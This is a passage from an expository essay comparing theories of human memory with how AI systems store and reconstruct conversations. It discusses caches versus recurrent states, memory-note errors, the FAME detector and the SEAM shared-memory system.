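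Both proposals exclude Kent, whose belief came from Gray. Langland-Hassan presents them as ways the causal theory could be true, not as established mechanisms. Neither explains how people recall what was distinctive about an event. The woman may have had only one such dinner, and she may have props for overcooked fish and broken glasses, but something must also record that both belong to the same evening. A record of which props to combine is itself a trace of one event. In Spens and Burgess's model, the language model supplies the props, and the stored gist and surprising phrases record which ones to use.

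### The feeling of having been there

On some theories, the painter isn't remembering. In *What memory is*, Klein (2014) accepts that a memory needs a causal link to the past but denies that the link is enough, because skills, beliefs and plans also result from past experience. In Klein's view, a mental state is a memory only if the person experiences it as reliving something from her own past. Psychologists call this kind of experience autonoetic awareness.

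Michaelian and Robins describe a patient, R.B., who could retrieve information from his past experiences but had no sense that the memories were his. The causal theory implies that he was remembering, but Klein's view implies that he wasn't. Andonovski and Michaelian treat cases of this kind as evidence that this sense of ownership is not essential, because the rest of the process can go on without it. The two sides agree about what R.B. could do, so his case can't show which of them uses the word "memory" correctly.

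At its most modest, Klein's condition would require a model to predict when people will say that they relive an event. That would already be hard, because people can also have this feeling about things that didn't happen. Roediger and McDermott's participants, for example, claimed to remember hearing words that had not been presented. MINERVA 2 and REM can signal that an item is familiar, but an item can be familiar without seeming to come from one's own past. GENESIS uses time stamps to place memories in a sequence, but the model has no self to which those events could have happened.

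A stronger demand is that the model itself have the feeling of remembering. Matching people's reports couldn't show this, since a program could print "I remember hearing it" exactly as often as people say it. Klein leaves the memory of computational devices out of his discussion. Psychologists need a model to explain how people remember, and it can do that without remembering anything itself, just as a model of ant navigation can explain how ants get home without travelling.

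### One network, one dinner, three verdicts

Suppose the woman also had a fourth dinner, with all eight features, and kept no trace of it. Hopfield's network, which stored only the other three, settles on the complete dinner when cued with the tablecloth, so its output now matches a real evening. On the causal theory this match is a coincidence, but on the simulation theory it is remembering, provided that the cue concerned that evening and the network is usually accurate. If the fourth dinner had left her with only the belief that she had once eaten such a dinner, and she relied on that belief to recall it, Langland-Hassan's version of the causal theory would also count her recall as remembering.

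The same disagreement applies to the other models. In the last column of the table, we assume that each model is usually accurate and is responding to a cue for the event in question.

| What the model does | Causal theory with one trace per event | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R gives Ms Hill's room number when someone asks for Ms Hall's | Remembers, but about the wrong guest | Fails to remember |
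| MINERVA 2 returns a real dinner because the cue fits that evening best | Remembers | Remembers |
| The Bayesian model has no trace of an apple and correctly gives the average size | Does not remember | Remembers |
| Spens and Burgess's model retells the aquarium visit with the stored nap and an invented shark tank | Remembers the nap but not the shark tank | Remembers the visit, with a mistake |
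| Their trained language model, without the hippocampal trace, correctly reports that Jane overslept | Unclear, because all the stories share the same connections | Remembers |

None of these models meets Klein's condition. The first row shows that the theories can disagree even about stored records. If each trace belongs to one event, the trace a person retrieves determines which event she is remembering, whatever she believes. Langland-Hassan's example is Lucy, who thinks she is recalling her sixth birthday party when the trace comes from her eighth. On the simulation theory, she is remembering the event that her memory system was trying to represent.

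Researchers could make the last row clearer by retraining the language model on the 499 stories other than Jane's and giving it the same opening line. If Jane still overslept in the new version, the model could have got this from what usually happens in stories about first days at work. If she didn't, its earlier answer probably depended on learning her story. The two models might retell the story equally well when Jane's story is included in the training, so their retellings alone would not reveal the difference.

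## What reconstruction means for AI systems with memory

Engineers can choose whether an AI system keeps an exact record of an event or only enough to rebuild it, a choice nobody can make for a brain. Suppose the woman tells an AI assistant about her dinner and asks it a month later what she said. If the assistant consults the original conversation, it has no gap to fill with bread. If it consults a summary, it may have to fill gaps much as she did. An assistant can also combine exact records with reconstruction, because a language model can draw on information from four places.

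### Four places to keep a conversation

Training stores information in a model's weights, the strengths of its connections. Spens and Burgess's language model stored Jane's first day at work this way, mixed in with hundreds of other stories. Weights can also hold a near-copy of a text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books, and all of some, although most models memorised little of many other books.

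Copying of this kind seems to need repetition. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that models with fewer than 6.9 billion weights are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage word for word after training on it once. Even an exact match does not prove that a model stored a copy. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) points out that a model that has learned a template, such as a numbered list of chapters, may produce a sequence perfectly without having seen it in training. Recall from a model's weights is therefore usually closer to reconstruction than to copying, with some striking exceptions.

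A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes a key and a value for each token in its context, the text it is working on, and keeps them in a cache. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory, because the model can use it to answer new questions without changing its weights. The cache is a key-value memory like those Gershman and colleagues describe, and if one key matches far better than the rest, reading from the cache is close to copying. As Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory for Large Language Models*, the cache preserves each token with little compression but grows with every token the model reads.

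Other models combine everything they read into a fixed-size state that they keep updating, and reading from that state is closer to reconstruction than to looking up a stored copy. The state is no bigger after a million tokens than after a thousand, so on average it has a thousandth as much room per token. *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes that this increases interference and makes fine details harder to retrieve.

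Software can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches an outside store and puts what it finds into the context. Spens and Burgess borrowed this method as a model of the brain. A store of transcripts keeps the woman's own words, so searching it is close to copying. Many memory products instead have a language model write short notes about her, so the assistant has to rebuild the conversation from the notes. Even with her exact words in its context, the assistant generates a new reply and could add bread to it.

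### Deleting half of a model's memory

Some recent models have both a cache and a running state, so researchers can compare the two within one network. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had such models read a text, then deleted either the cache or the running state before asking a question.

In two of the models, the cache alone preserved between 64 and 98 per cent of normal accuracy on questions that asked for a key's value in a small dictionary or the item at a given position in a list. The running state alone produced no correct answers to these questions, but it did carry over instructions. After being told to answer only in French, a model with only the cache greeted the user in English, although it correctly answered "French" when asked which language it should be using.

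The researchers also tested the models on DRM lists of eight to ten words, asking whether an exact word had been on the list. With both kinds of memory, none of the models accepted any lures. The table compares their results with only one kind of memory to those of the students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment.

| Memory available | Studied words accepted | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
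|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 86% | 84% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, running state only | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, cache only | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, running state only | 98% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, cache only | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, running state only | 72% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, cache only | 71% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B, running state only | 99% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1-7B, cache only | 100% | 60% | 56% |

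Three of these four models rejected nearly all the lures when they had only the cache, but accepted many of them when they had only the running state. The exception, Falcon-H1-7B, accepted more than half of the unrelated words too when it had only the cache. The pattern also did not hold in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which accepted 29 per cent of lures with either kind of memory alone.

The running state seems to store features of the words but not which features belonged together. After a list containing *sunflower* and *moonlight*, models with only the running state sometimes accepted *sunlight* as a word from the list, a kind of mistake people also make. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32 per cent of such combinations, compared with 18 and 5 per cent when the list had contained only one of the two parts.

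These results support Barman and colleagues' suggestion that language models reject lures because they can check the exact words in their context. But deleting one kind of memory puts a network in a condition that never occurred during training, which may itself cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the cache from one text with the running state from another. In the two models they focused on, at least 99 per cent of answers used the facts from the first text and the language of the second. That experiment did not include lures, so the objection still applies to the results in the table. The failure to retrieve exact items also does not show that a running state cannot hold them, since models with only a running state can retrieve some.

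### Errors that enter with the notes

When an assistant relies on notes, its memory can be wrong before anyone asks it a question. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested five memory products, one of them in two versions, on long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users whose jobs, health and tastes changed over time. It compared each system's notes with those the system should have made, then asked 3,467 questions. In the shorter set of conversations, the systems answered between 35 and 67 per cent of questions correctly and gave wrong or invented answers to between 15 and 30 per cent. They left the rest unanswered because they lacked the information.

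Part of the test resembles the experiments with misleading accounts. The assistant mentions something false that the user never confirms, and the system should leave it out of its notes. In one error the paper describes, the assistant mentions a friend called Mark, the user's reply names Joseph, and the system records Mark. MemOS recorded 74 per cent of the facts it should have but ignored only 45 per cent of the planted falsehoods. Memobase ignored 81 per cent of the falsehoods but recorded only 15 per cent of the facts. A system can avoid false notes by writing very few, so quantity and accuracy need separate scores here too.

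### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Some AI agents repeatedly rewrite their notes to extract general lessons from completed tasks, much like de Cheveigné's diarist, who works only from yesterday's version. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that agents can perform worse with these notes than with none.

One experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without any notes. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The model then wrote notes about the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead updated its notes on all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds.

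The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes. Its average success rate was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one round of note-taking and 38.5 per cent after ten. Chance could explain some of the first drop, because the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew the model could solve, but it is much less likely to explain the drop between the first round and the tenth.

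Another experiment varied what the model could do with its notes.

| Permitted changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier notes | 43.2% |
| Add new notes while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes | 64.0% |
| Add new notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| None (the agent keeps the original records instead) | 76.6% |

Letting the model add notes but not rewrite them gained about 7 percentage points, and hiding the earlier notes gained another 20. These figures suggest that old mistakes may do much of their harm by causing errors in new notes, although Zhang and colleagues describe rewriting as the most damaging step. The model also lost some information when it first summarised the records, since even the best notes did worse than the originals.

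Many of the faulty notes mixed up different kinds of problem or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. One note led a shopping agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and the agent did better once the researchers deleted the note.

Constant rewriting did badly in these results, but they do not show that summaries are always harmful. When newer models had full control of their own notes, they improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 per cent without notes to a peak of 58 per cent, then fell to 48 per cent, which was still above its score without notes. In some tests of everyday computer tasks, models did better with notes than with the original records.

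### A sound lesson in the wrong place

Accurate notes can also mislead. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" for a lesson that an agent applies where it no longer holds. This is closer to a misleading schema than to recalling an event that never happened.

In one test, the agent's memory contains six film reviews, and every positive review carries the tag "[!]". The researchers then show it a negative review with the same tag. If the agent classes the review as positive, it has learned to rely on the tag instead of the review's content. Other tests remove the tag or replace film reviews with tweets. Others use a memory in which higher version numbers mean older software, and check whether the agent goes back to the usual convention.

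Their method, FAME, looks for the error before the model answers. It records the network's internal activity, *h*, when the model reads its memory, M, with a familiar question, qᵢ, and again with a changed question, q′. It then averages the difference:

Δ = average of [h(M, q′) − h(M, qᵢ)],

leaving the familiar question out of the memory each time. The direction of Δ indicates whether the model is moving towards a different answer. If the changed question calls for a new answer and Δ doesn't point towards it, FAME flags a false memory. If the old lesson should still hold, FAME flags a large move away from it.

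The table compares FAME with the best of five simpler methods. A score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen false memory above a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | FAME | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Tag kept, review negative | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Tag removed | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Tweets instead of film reviews | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Reversed version numbers | 0.76 | 0.65 |

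The simpler methods included measuring how far the internal activity moved in any direction and how similar the new question was to the old ones. The model's confidence in its answer scored only between 0.50 and 0.68. On harder problems in arithmetic, programming and reasoning, FAME scored between 0.72 and 0.86, and the best competing method on each test scored between 0.67 and 0.84.

These scores measure how well a method finds errors, not how often agents make them. In one example, whether a model made an error depended on how many arithmetic problems it had stored. The problems involved a total that doubled on Tuesday. With up to eight in memory, the model correctly answered 50 to a new question that required no doubling, but with 12 or more it answered 100.

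FAME needs access to a network's internal activity, and Tran and colleagues tested it only on small models. Someone also has to decide in advance whether a lesson should carry over to the new situation, which may be the hardest part in practice.

### A memory that reconstructs on purpose

Most of these systems reconstruct the past to save space or extract lessons. Reconstruction is itself the purpose of *SEAM* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a shared memory for people who live or work near one another. Members post text, photographs, videos or speech, and the system identifies how the posts are related. In a two-week trial, 46 people contributed 345 posts, from which SEAM wrote 246 pages about the community's people, places, pets and habits.

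SEAM answers each post by searching in a loop, and its answer may be a conclusion that no single post contains. A language model chooses which pages and posts to look at, reads them, and judges what it has established and what is missing. If necessary, it searches again. For example, if a member asks where to find Mimi, the first search may establish that Mimi is a black cat usually seen in one part of the campus. The next can look for photographs of black cats taken there, including some posted by people who never knew her name.

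The system has several ways to check such conclusions. Its replies must cite the posts behind each claim. They may not cite the system's own pages because, unlike the posts, the pages keep changing. Members can correct a reply or comment on a page. A separate program periodically rereads the whole memory to merge duplicates, repair errors and record points it cannot resolve. Over 205 runs, it made 251 repairs and recorded 185 unresolved points.

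In one correction, a member commented that an animal SEAM had labelled as a cat in a blurry photograph was a pet rat. The checking program judged the label too confident, but the photograph was too unclear to confirm the comment, and the commenter hadn't taken it. The program therefore changed the page to describe an unidentified small pet. People in Goldsmith's experiments also retreated to vaguer answers.

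A citation shows that a post exists, but the conclusion drawn from it may be wrong. For instance, SEAM inferred that several members lived together because they posted domestic scenes from the same location. It also reasons about photographs from descriptions written by another model, so a mistake in a description may be caught only by a person looking at the picture. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the system's conclusions were correct. Members left only 27 ratings, and they gave a correct answer as the reason for just two of the 23 positive ones.

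### Bread from a person and bread from a machine

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the woman that the waiter brought bread. Her memory made the same mistake for a similar reason, since both filled a gap with what usually happens in restaurants. Researchers often call such additions hallucinations when a language model makes them. How closely a hallucination resembles a human memory error depends on where the assistant got the added detail.

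If she never told the assistant about the dinner, it has no trace of such a conversation and has made up the whole account from general knowledge, which Robins would call confabulation. People can also come to remember events that never happened. In the shopping-centre studies this took sustained suggestion, whereas a language model may need only a question that assumes the event took place.

If the assistant kept a note about the overcooked fish and added the bread on its own, its reply is much closer to human recall, because it combines the note, a trace of a real conversation, with a schema. The assistant still knows about the dinner only second-hand, as the woman's brother does, so it can misremember what she told it but not the dinner itself.

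A third possibility is that the assistant has the complete transcript in its outside store but fails to open it, though it could check there whether the woman had mentioned the bread. This has no close parallel in unaided human memory. The woman cannot find out whether the bread was real by searching her memory harder, and she has no record of the evening to check unless someone filmed it.

A record also makes errors easier to trace. Psychologists still disagree about when a DRM lure enters memory, but Chen and colleagues could read the notes and see that many of the errors were already there.

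### Summaries or transcripts

In *A Scenario-Driven Cognitive Approach to Next-Generation AI Memory*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that AI memory should work more like human memory. They say people strengthen important memories, let others fade and revise what they know without starting again. In their example, a reader learns at school that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because he was stubborn, then finds a biography that blames poor intelligence. She compares the two accounts and updates her understanding, whereas someone would have to change the entry in a database.

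Cai and colleagues accept that recall can distort the past and that each recall may strengthen the distortion. They also consider human memory easier to explain, since people can often say why they remember something, and note that law and healthcare need reasoning that others can trace. The claim about explanation is the least convincing part of their case, because Roediger and McDermott's students also explained why they accepted many of the lures by saying they remembered hearing them.

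Exact records are better for accountability. If the assistant gives the woman bad advice because of something it believes she said, a transcript will show whether she said it. Information in the weights can't be checked this way, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes such memory as less transparent and harder to edit safely. A transcript can still contain falsehoods, such as the assistant's remark about Mark, so it also has to show who said what.

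The usual objection to exact records is that they take up too much space. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) suggests that the limit is further off than it seems. Its method keeps distant parts of the cache exactly as the model computed them, and in a test at one million tokens it read all 14 items. With artificial substitutes for the model's own keys or values, it read none. Zhang and colleagues favour keeping original records but still expect them to grow too large eventually. Records also keep things that people never meant to share. Some of SEAM's users disliked that it could find details in the background of their photographs.

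The other objection is that records do not generalise. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats reproducing details and applying experience to new situations as separate measures of an agent's memory, and a transcript guarantees only the first. But an agent can generalise from its records without summarising them in advance. It can read several old records before a new task and generalise from them then, as MINERVA 2 does from its separate traces, although each search takes longer.

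A memory system can keep original records alongside its summaries. SEAM does this with posts, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar separation. The system can then interpret freely in its summaries, as long as nothing overwrites the records and it consults them when a detail matters.

### What an error profile can show

The choice of test can affect whether a system seems to make the same kinds of errors as people. *CogBattery* (2026) compares language models with people on a range of psychological tasks. Without a warning, the models accepted 45 per cent of DRM lures and people accepted 77 per cent, which makes the models look more accurate. In another test, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words at the first attempt and people recalled 7.2. But the models produced about 19 intrusions when given cues, compared with one for people, and wrongly recognised 28 per cent of new words, compared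 with 4 per cent for people.

The result also depends on which models are included. Across all the models, the gap between acceptance of lures and of other new words was 0.29 smaller than in people. Among the 21 models that passed a preliminary check, it was only 0.06 smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Warnings reduced false recognition of lures by about five percentage points in both models and people. Both may check their memories in the same way, or may just become a little more cautious after a warning.

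A mismatch shows that the whole system behaves differently from people under those conditions, but one of its parts may still behave like them. Qwen3.5-9B accepted no lures with its memory intact, but when it had only its running state, it came within seven percentage points of Roediger and McDermott's students on all three kinds of word. From that running state alone, however, it could not retrieve a single item from a dictionary or a list, whereas the students had recalled most of the words they heard. The tasks differed, but the results are enough to show that a close match in recognition is weak evidence of a close match in recall.

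Testing predictions about how a memory works is more informative than comparing error rates. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* recommends testing for the fan effect. The more facts people learn about someone, the harder it becomes to retrieve any one of them, and models such as ACT-R predict how the facts should compete for retrieval. A language model that showed the effect in the predicted form would resemble people in more than its error rate.

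Deleting the cache made the models accept more lures, whereas amnesia seems to make people accept fewer. One likely reason is that amnesia weakens memory for a list's theme as well as its words, while the models' running state still held the theme after the deletion. The running state may therefore reproduce the errors of a healthy memory, but it is a poor model of what people with amnesia still remember.
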